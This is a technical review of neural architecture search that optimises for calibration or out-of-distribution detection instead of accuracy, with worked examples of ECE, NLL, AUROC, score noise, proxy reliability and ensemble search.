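# Neural architecture search for uncertainty: choosing architectures by calibration or out-of-distribution detection

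## How architecture search works and how a network's uncertainty is scored

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to choose a neural network's structure, meaning its operations, how they connect, and the number and width of its layers. Engineers long made these choices by hand, but since about 2017 researchers have used search programs to make many of them. These programs have nearly always ranked candidate networks by accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly.

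A much smaller body of work ranks candidates by the quality of their uncertainty. A classifier outputs a probability along with its answer, and people and machines act on that probability. The probability may be higher than the real rate of correct answers, or it may be high for an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a street sign shown to an animal classifier. A highly accurate network can still have either fault. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a study of predicting when drivers will change lanes, also makes the point that accuracy alone does not indicate whether a model is reliable.

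### The parts of a search

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, classified search methods by three parts, and later papers have mostly kept their scheme. The search space is the set of architectures that the algorithm may choose from. The search method (their term is search strategy) decides which candidate to try next. Performance estimation gives each candidate a score, if possible without training it fully. The score measures the search objective, which Elsken and colleagues said is typically predictive performance on unseen data. A search for uncertainty uses a different objective, such as calibration or out-of-distribution detection.

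Early searches composed whole networks layer by layer, which was very slow. Zoph and Vasudevan (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, had the algorithm design only two small modules, called cells, and built the network by stacking copies of them. A normal cell keeps the resolution of the image, and a reduction cell halves it. Each cell takes as input the arrays output by the two cells before it. To build a cell, the algorithm picks two of the available arrays, applies an operation to each (such as a 3×3 convolution, or a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each patch) and adds the results. Later rounds can then pick this sum as well. After five rounds the cell is complete, and its output joins the arrays that were never picked. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Neural Architecture Search*, put the number of networks in this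 "NASNet" space at $10^{35}$.

A cell that works well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, usually also works on the far larger ImageNet collection if the designer stacks more copies of it and widens them. But the designer fixes so much in advance that the candidate architectures are rather alike. White and colleagues note that accuracy varies little across the popular DARTS space, despite its $10^{18}$ architectures, and that sophisticated methods do only marginally better there than the average random pick. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) examined whether calibration varies more than accuracy in such a space, using a tabulated space called NATS-Bench.

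The simplest search method draws architectures at random, trains them all and keeps the one with the best validation score. Random search is hard to beat by much. With $k$ draws, the expected rank of the winner is in the top $100/k$ per cent of the space, so a hundred training runs are enough to reach the top 1% on average.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, made small changes to good candidates instead of drawing each candidate independently. Their program keeps a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it samples 25 of them, takes the most accurate as the parent and changes it in one place, rewiring a connection or swapping an operation. It trains this child, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member, even if it is the best. The usual practice of removing the worst member tends to narrow the search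 too early to designs that scored well at the start. One experiment trained 20,000 small networks on 450 graphics processors (GPUs) over about seven days. An enlarged version of the resulting design reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. Evolution was ahead of reinforcement learning, then the dominant method, early in the search and about level with it at the end. Both did better than random search.

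Few groups can pay for 20,000 training runs. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham and Guan, 2018) treats every candidate as part of one larger graph that contains all the options. Its method, ENAS, trains that graph, which later papers call a "supernet", and the candidates share its weights instead of being trained separately. The compute needed grows linearly with the number of available operations, while the number of candidates grows exponentially.

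The saving relies on the assumption that candidates rank in roughly the same order with borrowed weights as with their own. The evidence for this is mixed, and the failures can be drastic. *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published results on NAS-Bench-201, a space of 15,625 cells with tabulated accuracies. On CIFAR-10, random search finds cells with 93.70% accuracy and regularized evolution finds cells with 93.92%, but the weight-sharing methods ENAS and DARTS both returned cells with 54.30%.

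DARTS (differentiable architecture search) nevertheless set off a large body of follow-up work, because it was cheap and elegant. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, turned the choice among operations into a matter of degree. Every connection $(i,j)$ in the cell carries all the candidate operations at once, and its output is their weighted average:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o^{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)})}\;o(x)$$

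The numbers $\alpha$ encode the architecture. If $\alpha$ for a convolution goes up, the connection behaves more like a convolution. Since the average changes smoothly with $\alpha$, gradient descent can adjust the architecture just as it adjusts ordinary weights $w$. The two sets of numbers solve different problems, one nested inside the other:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_{w}\,\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$$

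The weights minimise the loss on training data for a given architecture. The architecture minimises the loss on validation data, given the weights that training would produce for it. Solving the inner problem to the end would cost a full training run for every small change of $\alpha$, so DARTS alternates two cheap steps:

1. Move $\alpha$ down the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{val}(w-\xi\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha),\,\alpha)$. The first argument is a guess at the trained weights, one training step of size $\xi$ ahead.
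2. Move $w$ down the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha)$.

On CIFAR-10, the search used half of the training images to optimize $w$ and the other half to optimize $\alpha$. When the search ends, each node in the cell keeps its two strongest incoming operations, and the resulting network is trained from scratch.

Fitting $\alpha$ and $w$ on separate data is essential. When Liu and colleagues fitted them together on all the data, two variants gave test errors of 4.16% and 3.56%, worse than the 3.29% of random search. With separate data, DARTS reached 2.76% in about four GPU-days, an improvement of about half a percentage point over random search. A NASNet network of similar size had reached 2.65%, but that took 2,000 GPU-days.

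The outer loss in the nested formula can be any quantity computed from a trained network's outputs on held-out data, not just accuracy. DARTS requires that quantity to have a usable gradient, whereas random search and evolution only need a number to rank architectures by.

### What searches have optimised

In practice, searches have scored architectures by accuracy, and the field's best-known results are accuracy records. White and colleagues trace architecture search back to the late 1980s and its revival to a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le, who ran reinforcement learning on 800 GPUs for two weeks to get competitive results on CIFAR-10 and a text corpus. Zoph and Vasudevan then reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 2.4%. On ImageNet, their network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human-designed network and used 28% less computation.

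Architecture search was next applied to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Auto-DeepLab* that a fixed outer stack of cells suits classification but not segmentation, which also requires the network to preserve fine spatial detail. Their search therefore chose the path of resolutions through the network as well as the cell. Like DARTS, it used separate data to optimise the weights and the architecture. The search took three GPU-days on street scenes, compared with 2,600 for an earlier segmentation search. Ardywibowo, Boluki and colleagues (2020) wrote in *NADS* that nobody had yet developed a search algorithm for uncertainty or for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they proposed one.

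Accuracy is still the usual measure of a candidate architecture. *HERCULES* (2026) defines standard NAS as the search for the single most accurate architecture, and *PTQ-NAS-Bench* (2026) describes a candidate's quality as "most commonly its accuracy". Recent searches also account for computation and latency. Some set a limit, as in *CoLLM-NAS* (2025), which instructs a language model to propose architectures that exceed a target accuracy while using fewer than a given number of arithmetic operations. Others look for the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. *LLM-NAS* (Zhu, Zhang and Huang, 2025) does this for accuracy and latency, and reports up to 54% lower latency than its baselines at similar accuracy.

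A third option folds everything into one reward. Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, score a candidate $a$ by

$$R(a)=A(a)-0.2\,\frac{T(a)}{T_B}-\max\!\left(0,\frac{M(a)-M_B}{M_B}\right)$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $T$ latency, $M$ memory, and $T_B$ and $M_B$ are the budgets for the last two. A candidate that uses up its whole latency budget loses 0.2, as much as twenty points of accuracy. One that is wildly overconfident loses nothing.

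Searches for language-model architectures follow the same pattern, often using perplexity (how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better) alongside accuracy. Much of this work looks for hybrids, which replace some attention layers with layers that need less compute on long texts. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) lists three systems that search for the arrangement of layers, including *Nemotron-Flash* (2025), which lowers perplexity while meeting a target decoding speed. When its search limited the number of parameters instead, the resulting design beat all the 500-million-parameter baselines by more than 0.74 in perplexity and 1.21 points in accuracy. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) starts from a trained model and selects the version with the most attention layers replaced, provided validation performance drops by no more than 5%. *DASH* (2026) applies differentiable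 search to hybrid attention and takes minutes on one GPU. *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language Models* (Wang, 2025) searches for compact models to reduce computation and memory use.

None of these lists calibration among its objectives. The closest recent case is Wang, Tang and Ouyang (2025), in *A Neural Architecture Search Method using Auxiliary Evaluation Metric*, who add validation loss as a second objective beside accuracy. That loss responds to misplaced confidence, but they present it as a way to get competitive image classifiers. Even calibration researchers tend to choose the architecture first and address confidence later. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) proposes a new way to correct a network's probabilities, but its networks came from an automatic search for the highest validation accuracy. Two of the few exceptions are *Hardware-Aware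 Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024), which searches over dropout for reliable uncertainty, and *Can Dense Connectivity Benefit Outlier Detection?* (2024), which searches for networks that detect outliers.

### Two meanings of "uncertainty-aware"

Titles are an unreliable way to find more exceptions, because many NAS papers use "uncertainty-aware" or "calibrated" to describe the predictor that guides the search. This predictor estimates a candidate's accuracy or speed before it is tested, and tracking how reliable its estimates are can save a lot of work. These searches don't select the final network for its own calibration.

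*QuaNAS* (Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues, 2026) has "uncertainty-aware" in its subtitle, and its search target is validation accuracy. The method treats the results of earlier searches as hints that may be unreliable. After every short training run, it updates the estimated reliability of those hints using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each of its predictions. On twelve new datasets, the method found accurate networks faster than five baselines, with an average shortfall from the best candidate during the search that was 2.7 to 3.9 times smaller.

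Brandimarte and colleagues use "calibrated coverage" to describe a filter that computes an upper bound on the reward of an untested candidate and discards the candidate if the bound is too low. Coverage is calibrated when the true reward stays under the bound as often as the user requested, and the filter matched that rate to within about one part in a thousand. It still discarded many good candidates when short training runs were a poor guide to final accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues instead use "calibration" for the six weight updates that their supernet receives before it scores a candidate. These updates raised validation accuracy by 0.577 points.

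Some searches also apply the standard tools of uncertainty research to their own predictions about candidate networks. *HiFi-LLP* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of its latency predictions and measures latency on the real hardware when that uncertainty is high. *LLMForge* (2026), a search for small language models, uses Monte Carlo dropout, a way to get error bars from a network, inside its predictor. *NeuroPareto* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.032 for the model that guides its search. Uncertainty about a candidate's accuracy or running time belongs to the search, whereas a network's own uncertainty is about its outputs, such as the label of an image.

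### Scoring a network's confidence

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit $z_k$, and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on wireless sensing, explains that answers given with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time.

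The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* credits to Naeini and colleagues. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a network might make 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95 and 40 at confidence 0.65. It gets 51 of the first group right, so its accuracy there is 0.85, which is 0.10 below its confidence. It gets 26 of the second group right, so its accuracy there is 0.65, equal to its confidence. The ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0=0.06$.

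A network can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is a problem when searching for architectures by ECE. The network in the example is right 77 times in 100. Another network with the same accuracy that reports a confidence of 0.77 on every input would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. ECE also depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, and sorting predictions into bins makes it hard to optimize with gradient methods such as DARTS.

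Two other scores do not use bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the true answer. The Brier score is $\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both. Statisticians call them proper scores because a network gets the best expected value by outputting the true probabilities. If the example has only two classes, each of the 60 overconfident predictions, made at confidence 0.95, has an NLL of 0.05 if correct and 3.00 if wrong, and their average is 0.49. If the network had given the same answers at confidence 0.85, the average NLL would be 0.42, and the Brier score would fall from 0.275 to 0.255.

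However, a network can improve these scores, such as NLL, either by being right more often or by matching its confidence better to its accuracy, and the total does not show which. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) therefore tracks the calibration error separately from the rest of the loss, called refinement. It also plots accuracy against calibration error for snapshots of a single image classifier, saved at every tenth epoch of training. Several of the snapshots lie on the Pareto front, so among them higher accuracy comes only with worse calibration. All the snapshots have the same architecture, so a difference in calibration between two networks may come from how long each one trained.

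The cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on is the average NLL, and perplexity is its exponential, so older searches that used either one rewarded calibrated probabilities in a weak sense. Liu, Chen and colleagues updated the segmentation architecture by the gradient of this loss, and Gandhi and colleagues rank candidates by it. But supernet searches compute the score with shared, half-trained weights, and the papers compare their finished networks by accuracy, so they usually don't report those networks' calibration.

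Three standard remedies work without any search:

- Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's logits by one number $T$, which one fits on validation data. A $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence and leaves the answers, and so the accuracy, unchanged.
- A deep ensemble trains the same architecture several times from different random starts and averages the predictions. Where the members disagree, the average is less confident, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats that disagreement as a signal of what the model has not learned.
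- Monte Carlo dropout uses one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and here it stays on at prediction time too, so that repeated passes over the same input give different outputs to average.

How much temperature scaling helps depends on the kind of miscalibration. In *MUSE* it cut the ECE by 45 to 70% across four datasets. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* cites a driving model where it lowered the ECE only from 0.043 to 0.038. The two-class example shows why the correction can be partial. A temperature of 1.7 lowers the confidence of the overconfident predictions from 0.95 to the correct 0.85, but it also lowers that of the well-calibrated ones from 0.65 to 0.59, leaving an ECE of about 0.024.

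### Inputs from outside the training data

Everything so far assumes that test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs come from a different source, and OoD detection means flagging them, normally by computing an uncertainty score and setting a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence already described. An input is flagged if this score is low. Architecture appears to affect how well detection works. *Can Dense Connectivity Benefit Outlier Detection?* cites earlier work in which networks of nearly equal accuracy differed clearly in how well this score detected OoD inputs, and gives this as the reason for its search.

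The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random OoD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two OoD inputs score 0.4 and 0.7. The OoD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 83%. Random scores would give about 50%. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. If OoD inputs count as the positives, an FPR95 of 30% means that a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them also flags 30% of the in-distribution inputs. Some papers count the in-distribution inputs as the positives, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

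Both detection measures depend only on the order of the scores. A network whose confidences are all far too high will still detect well if they are reliably lower on out-of-distribution inputs, even though its ECE will be poor. A network can also have a good ECE and detect poorly, because ECE on ordinary test data involves no out-of-distribution inputs. A search that optimises either calibration or detection may therefore not improve the other.

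Detection is also different from OoD generalisation, which means labelling inputs correctly even when they come from a changed source, such as recognising a dog in a sketch after training on photographs. Detection flags inputs that belong to no known class, because any label the network can give them is wrong. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) uses data augmentation and architecture search to pursue generalisation. NAS-OoD, a search method from 2021, has the same goal, although its name suggests detection.

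## What changes when the search objective is uncertainty

If calibration error replaced accuracy as the objective of an architecture search, the program would still run but might return a network that has learned nothing.

### Scores with useless optima

On a dataset with ten balanced classes, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image has an ECE of exactly 0, the best possible score, because its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right one time in ten. It also gives the same uncertainty to every input, familiar or not, so its AUROC for OoD detection is 50%, the same as guessing.

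Real search spaces contain such networks. In the NATS-Bench topology space, one of the five options for each connection in a cell is a "zero" operation that passes nothing on. If a cell uses only this operation, no information about the image reaches the output, so the network can learn at most how common each class is. For this kind of reason, *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* warns against choosing the network with the lowest ECE. It proposes the Harmonic Calibration Score, which combines calibration with accuracy.

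A proper score such as NLL rules the constant classifier out. The true class always gets a probability of 0.1, so the NLL is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, far worse than that of any competent classifier. To see why, let $p$ be a network's output and let $q$ be the actual class frequencies among all the inputs that get that same output. The expected NLL then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_y]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}\Big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

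The calibration term is zero when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The refinement term is small when the network sorts inputs into groups whose labels are nearly certain. The constant classifier has perfect calibration but puts all images into one group, so its refinement term is 2.30, the largest possible here. For the 60 overconfident predictions in the earlier two-class example, the average NLL of 0.49 is 0.42 from refinement plus 0.07 from calibration.

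Temperature scaling can lower only the calibration term. It changes the stated probabilities, but inputs that shared an output before still share one afterwards, so refinement stays the same. A search by raw NLL may therefore select an architecture for an advantage that other candidates could have gained by fitting one number. Fitting a temperature for each candidate before scoring it would avoid this. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the calibrator together with the network. They treat this as a nested problem, much as DARTS does, with cross-entropy as the only loss. The method needs no separate calibration data and adds one setting, the calibrator's learning rate. They report that it outperforms the best existing calibrators. It trains a given network rather than choosing one, but a search could score its candidates the same way.

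Because NLL also rewards accuracy, a paper that searches by it should report calibration separately.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Another remedy is to add several scores together. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* ranks arrangements of dropout layers by

$$\eta\,\text{Accuracy}-\mu\,\text{ECE}+\beta\,\text{aPE}-\lambda\,\text{Latency}$$

where aPE is the average entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, of the network's predictions on images of random noise. Entropy is high when no class gets much more probability than the others, which is the right response to noise. The constant classifier would win on this term too, with 2.30, so among the three terms that concern predictions only accuracy counts against it.

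The choice of weights matters because the criteria conflict. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet18, a standard network, using Masksembles (dropout with a fixed set of masks) in every position gave the lowest ECE, 3.6%, but an entropy of only 0.626. Using Bernoulli dropout (ordinary random dropout) in every position gave the highest entropy, 0.989, but an ECE of 7.4%. The two designs have the same latency and almost the same accuracy. If $\eta$ and $\mu$ are both 1, with accuracy and ECE in percentage points, the Bernoulli design scores higher when $\beta$ exceeds 10.8. Whether $\beta$ should be 10 or 12 depends on what the user wants, so no experiment can settle it.

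The alternative is to find the Pareto front first and choose a network once the trade-offs are visible, which is the purpose that *Latency-Aware Neural Architecture Search with Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives for such a front. Repeating a weighted-sum search with different weights can trace a front, but *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls so many runs prohibitive. Weighted sums can also miss parts of the front. Suppose that network A has 94% accuracy and an ECE of 5%, B has 93.4% and 4.2%, and C has 93% and 3%. All three are on the front. Yet if the score is accuracy minus $\mu$ times ECE, B beats A only when $\mu$ is above 0.75 and beats C only when $\mu$ is below 0.33, so no value of $\mu$ selects B.

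A front of accuracy against ECE has the problem that it includes the constant classifier, which nothing dominates because nothing has a lower ECE. Researchers commonly judge a front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a user-supplied reference point. If the reference point is at 90% accuracy, for example, networks below that level add nothing to the hypervolume.

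### Small differences and noisy scores

Even with a sensible objective, the candidates may be too close to rank. In the search experiments of *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, regularized evolution guided by accuracy found networks with 93.91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ECE of 4.20%. The same algorithm guided by a calibration-heavy version of the combined score found networks with 93.62% accuracy and an ECE of 3.90%. Changing the objective lowered both accuracy and ECE by about 0.3 percentage points.

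Compare that with the noise from a finite validation set. For a network with a true accuracy of 94%, the standard error on 5,000 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94\times0.06}{5000}}\approx 0.0034,$$

or 0.34 percentage points. The noise in ECE is of the same order. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. On a set of this size, the gain in ECE from changing the objective would be about one standard error.

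ECE is also biased upwards, because it adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, and chance alone produces some gap in every bin. For example, a perfectly calibrated network might make 4,200 of its 5,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.99, and 200 each at 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. With ten bins, its measured ECE would average 0.5%, although the true value is zero. The bias grows with the number of bins and is worst for the best-calibrated candidates, which are the ones the search needs to distinguish.

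Scoring every candidate on the same images makes comparisons between them much less noisy. If two networks with 94% accuracy are tested on separate sets of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.48 points. On shared images, those that both networks get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 4% of the images, the standard error falls to 0.28 points. NLL is also an average over images, so the two networks' losses can be subtracted image by image in the same way. ECE is not such an average, so estimating the standard error of an ECE difference involves resampling the images many times and recomputing both networks' ECE on each resample.

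Even when architectures are compared on the same images, their scores still depend on randomness in training. The same architecture trained from another random initialization will get somewhat different scores, and measuring how much they vary requires training it repeatedly.

Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a search compares 100 equally good candidates. In the shared-image example, the noise specific to each candidate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks half a point better than it is. Lower ECE is better, so the winner's ECE is too low and it looks better calibrated than it is. A Pareto front has this problem at every point, because a candidate can get there through a lucky score on either axis. Retraining the chosen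 architecture and scoring it on data the search never used corrects the problem.

### Choosing the outliers

Ordinary validation data is enough to search for well-calibrated architectures. A search for OoD detection is harder to set up because nobody knows in advance what unusual inputs a deployed network will receive.

Ardywibowo and colleagues use no outliers, objecting that methods trained on OoD examples assume the structure of such data is known in advance, which can be wrong where new kinds of data keep arriving. Their networks are generative models, which estimate how likely an image is under the training distribution. Likelihood alone is a poor objective because such models sometimes give higher likelihoods to images from a different dataset than to images from the training distribution. Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for disagreement among architectures, which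 gives a score called WAIC.

Other searches make their own outliers. The dropout search uses Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as the training data, and other work generates outliers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce images like its training set. Some ensemble searches use corrupted validation images, such as blurred ones. A blurred photo of a dog still belongs to the dog class, so this tests whether confidence stays sensible as images get worse, not whether the network can flag inputs that belong to no class.

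The most direct option is to collect real anomalies, label them and reward the search for architectures that detect them. *AutoOD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to rebuild abnormal inputs badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as an outlier score. The search chooses six settings for each layer, such as the kernel size and the activation function. It also chooses how to measure the rebuilding error and which of four definitions of an outlier to use, for example distance from a centre or low density. With six layers, there are about $4\times10^{23}$ combinations.

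A recurrent network called the controller proposes models and is trained by reinforcement learning. The proposed models train on normal data only, and the controller's reward is their detection performance on a validation set in which 5% of the images are outliers. The controller also gets a bonus for exploring unfamiliar parts of the search space, and it replays its past successes. In a test with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the exploration bonus raised AUROC after 200 rounds from 96.5% to 98.5%, while replay added only about 0.1 percentage points.

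The chosen models detected some kinds of outliers much better than others. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, AutoOD reached an AUROC of 99.9% on two kinds of random noise, compared with about 86% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, AutoOD reached 80.0%, compared with 75.2% for the softmax score and 85.6% for ODIN. ODIN applies temperature scaling and a small change to the image before measuring a pretrained classifier's confidence. Scores near 100% barely distinguish candidates, so a search rewarded for detecting noise would get little guidance on harder cases like LSUN.

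AutoOD's results on industrial defects show how a search can become fitted to the outliers used to guide it. The MVTec-AD dataset has flawless products for training and a test set with various defects. Li and colleagues guided the search with half of that test set and tested on the other half, so the search used labelled examples of the same kinds of defect that appeared in the final test. On carpets, it found a model with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.59 for a hand-designed autoencoder whose score came from an earlier paper. Some of that gain may come from using labelled carpet defects in the search. A factory with a stock of labelled defects could fairly use them this way, but the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect a new kind of defect. A stricter test would exclude whole categories of outlier from the search.

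It is also hard to tell how much the architecture contributes to AutoOD's results. AutoOD changes the definition of an outlier and the loss along with the layers, and Li and colleagues compare the combination with complete rival methods. AutoOD also beat random search, but that comparison tests the search strategy and doesn't separate the effects of these choices either.

Labelled outliers are usually scarce, so noise is a problem here too, and a worse one. A validation set of 2,000 images with 5% outliers contains only 100 outliers. With that few, an AUROC of 80% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, by a standard approximation.

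### Shortcuts built for accuracy

Most searches cannot train every candidate fully, so they rely on shared weights, short training runs or zero-cost proxies. A zero-cost proxy is a formula that scores a network before training, often from a single small batch of data. White and colleagues report that many of these proxies take under five seconds per architecture, but caution that they may be unreliable in larger search spaces. Researchers designed and tested all these shortcuts mainly for accuracy.

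The usual test is Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of architecture pairs that the shortcut puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. At 0.5, the shortcut orders three pairs in four correctly.

| Shortcut | What it tries to rank | Kendall's $\tau$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernet accuracy, DARTS space | Accuracy | 0.38 | Ning and colleagues |
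| Supernet loss, DARTS space | Accuracy | 0.51 | Ning and colleagues |
| Incomplete training | Accuracy | 0.47 | *FairNAS* |
| Number of parameters, vision transformers | Accuracy | 0.46 | Ho and colleagues |
| Number of parameters, vision transformers | OoD detection on ImageNet-O | 0.36 | Ho and colleagues |
| Any of these | Calibration | no published figure found | |

*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that ranking architectures by supernet loss worked better than ranking them by supernet accuracy, even though accuracy was the target. The paper's explanation is that loss depends on the whole output distribution, so it spreads the candidates further apart. Of the architectures that supernet loss placed in the top 5%, 31% belonged there, compared with 14% for supernet accuracy. This is mildly encouraging for anyone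 who wants to search by NLL. But the paper also found that supernets favour simple architectures early in training, and this bias could distort a calibration ranking as well.

Improving the supernet does not reliably fix the problem. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) compared many ways of training supernets, and on two of three search spaces the supernet's accuracy was only weakly related to the quality of the final architectures. On NAS-Bench-201, the correlation reached 0.52. The table's figure for incomplete training comes from *FairNAS* (2019), which quotes it for an earlier method that it describes as slow.

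Ning and colleagues found that most zero-cost proxies ranked architectures no better than parameter count did. Most also gave similar rankings when the input was random noise instead of real images. A proxy that barely responds to its input seems unlikely to predict which networks will detect unfamiliar inputs.

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It scores 3,000 vision transformers, image networks built on attention, on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Seven of these measure accuracy. The eighth, ImageNet-O, contains images chosen to fool OoD detectors and is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric related to AUROC. All seven proxies in the results predicted ImageNet-O scores less well than parameter count did, though the best, DSS, was almost level at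 0.355. These figures are averages, and the results have a spread of about 0.36 across the search spaces, so the ranking of the proxies is shaky. The transformers also used weights inherited from supernets, so nobody knows how well the proxies would predict the detection scores of separately trained networks.

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, found that a single proxy is enough to predict ordinary accuracy in NAS-Bench-201, but that predicting robustness, meaning accuracy on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, takes several proxies together. Predicting calibration may also take several, but they did not test it.

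No published study appears to have measured how well supernet weights, short training or zero-cost proxies rank architectures by calibration. Short training is a particular concern because a candidate stopped early may not yet show the overconfidence it would develop later. *Calibrating a Deep Neural Network with Its Predecessors* (2023) cites earlier work that ties miscalibration to overfitting, which builds up as training goes on. The same paper adds that networks stopped at their best-fitting epoch are often poorly calibrated anyway, so short training could make calibration look either better or worse than it would after full training. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* evaluated networks after both 12 and 200 epochs, but used the comparison to study bin size, which had a larger effect at 12 epochs. A rank correlation between the two sets of ECE values would help show how well short training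 preserves the ranking.

Shared weights carry a similar risk. They are a compromise among many candidates and may fit none of them well, and a poorly fitted network can be less confident than the same architecture trained alone. The dropout search scored its candidates with shared weights. It also evaluated every configuration (256 for ResNet18) and confirmed that its evolutionary algorithm had found points on the Pareto front. That is a good check on the algorithm, but it can't show whether the same designs would perform best if trained separately. Until someone runs that comparison, it is safer to use shortcuts only to draw up a shortlist, then train those architectures fully before comparing their calibration.

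### Searching for a set of networks

Searches that optimize for accuracy nearly always return one architecture. But uncertainty can be estimated from disagreement among several networks, and the best set of networks isn't necessarily made up of the best individual ones.

Suppose networks A and B misclassify the same 6% of images, and C misclassifies a different 7%. Each gives the true class a probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. A and B each have an NLL of 0.35 and C has 0.37, so a search for single networks would discard C. But averaging A with B leaves the NLL at 0.35, while averaging A with C lowers it to 0.30, because whenever one of them is wrong, the other still gives the true class a probability of 0.8.

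The score therefore has to apply to the whole set, and there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five networks from a pool of 200. Scoring one set from stored predictions takes little compute, but scoring all of them takes a lot. *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search* (2023) describes a greedy method from earlier work that starts with the best single network and keeps adding whichever one most reduces the ensemble's validation loss.

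A search can also learn a distribution over architectures and draw ensemble members from it. Ardywibowo and colleagues do this for outlier detection. *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling* (2021) trains one supernet, derives a distribution over architectures from it, repeatedly draws sets of a fixed size, and keeps the set with the lowest estimated validation loss. This needs far less training than a pool of separate networks, but the estimates use the supernet's weights. The search needs to measure how much members disagree, and members that share weights may disagree less than they would after separate training.

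A deep ensemble usually improves NLL and calibration without any search. To show that architecture search added anything, a study has to compare its ensemble with a deep ensemble of the same size built from the best single architecture in the same search space.

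## Calibration measured across the NATS-Bench search space

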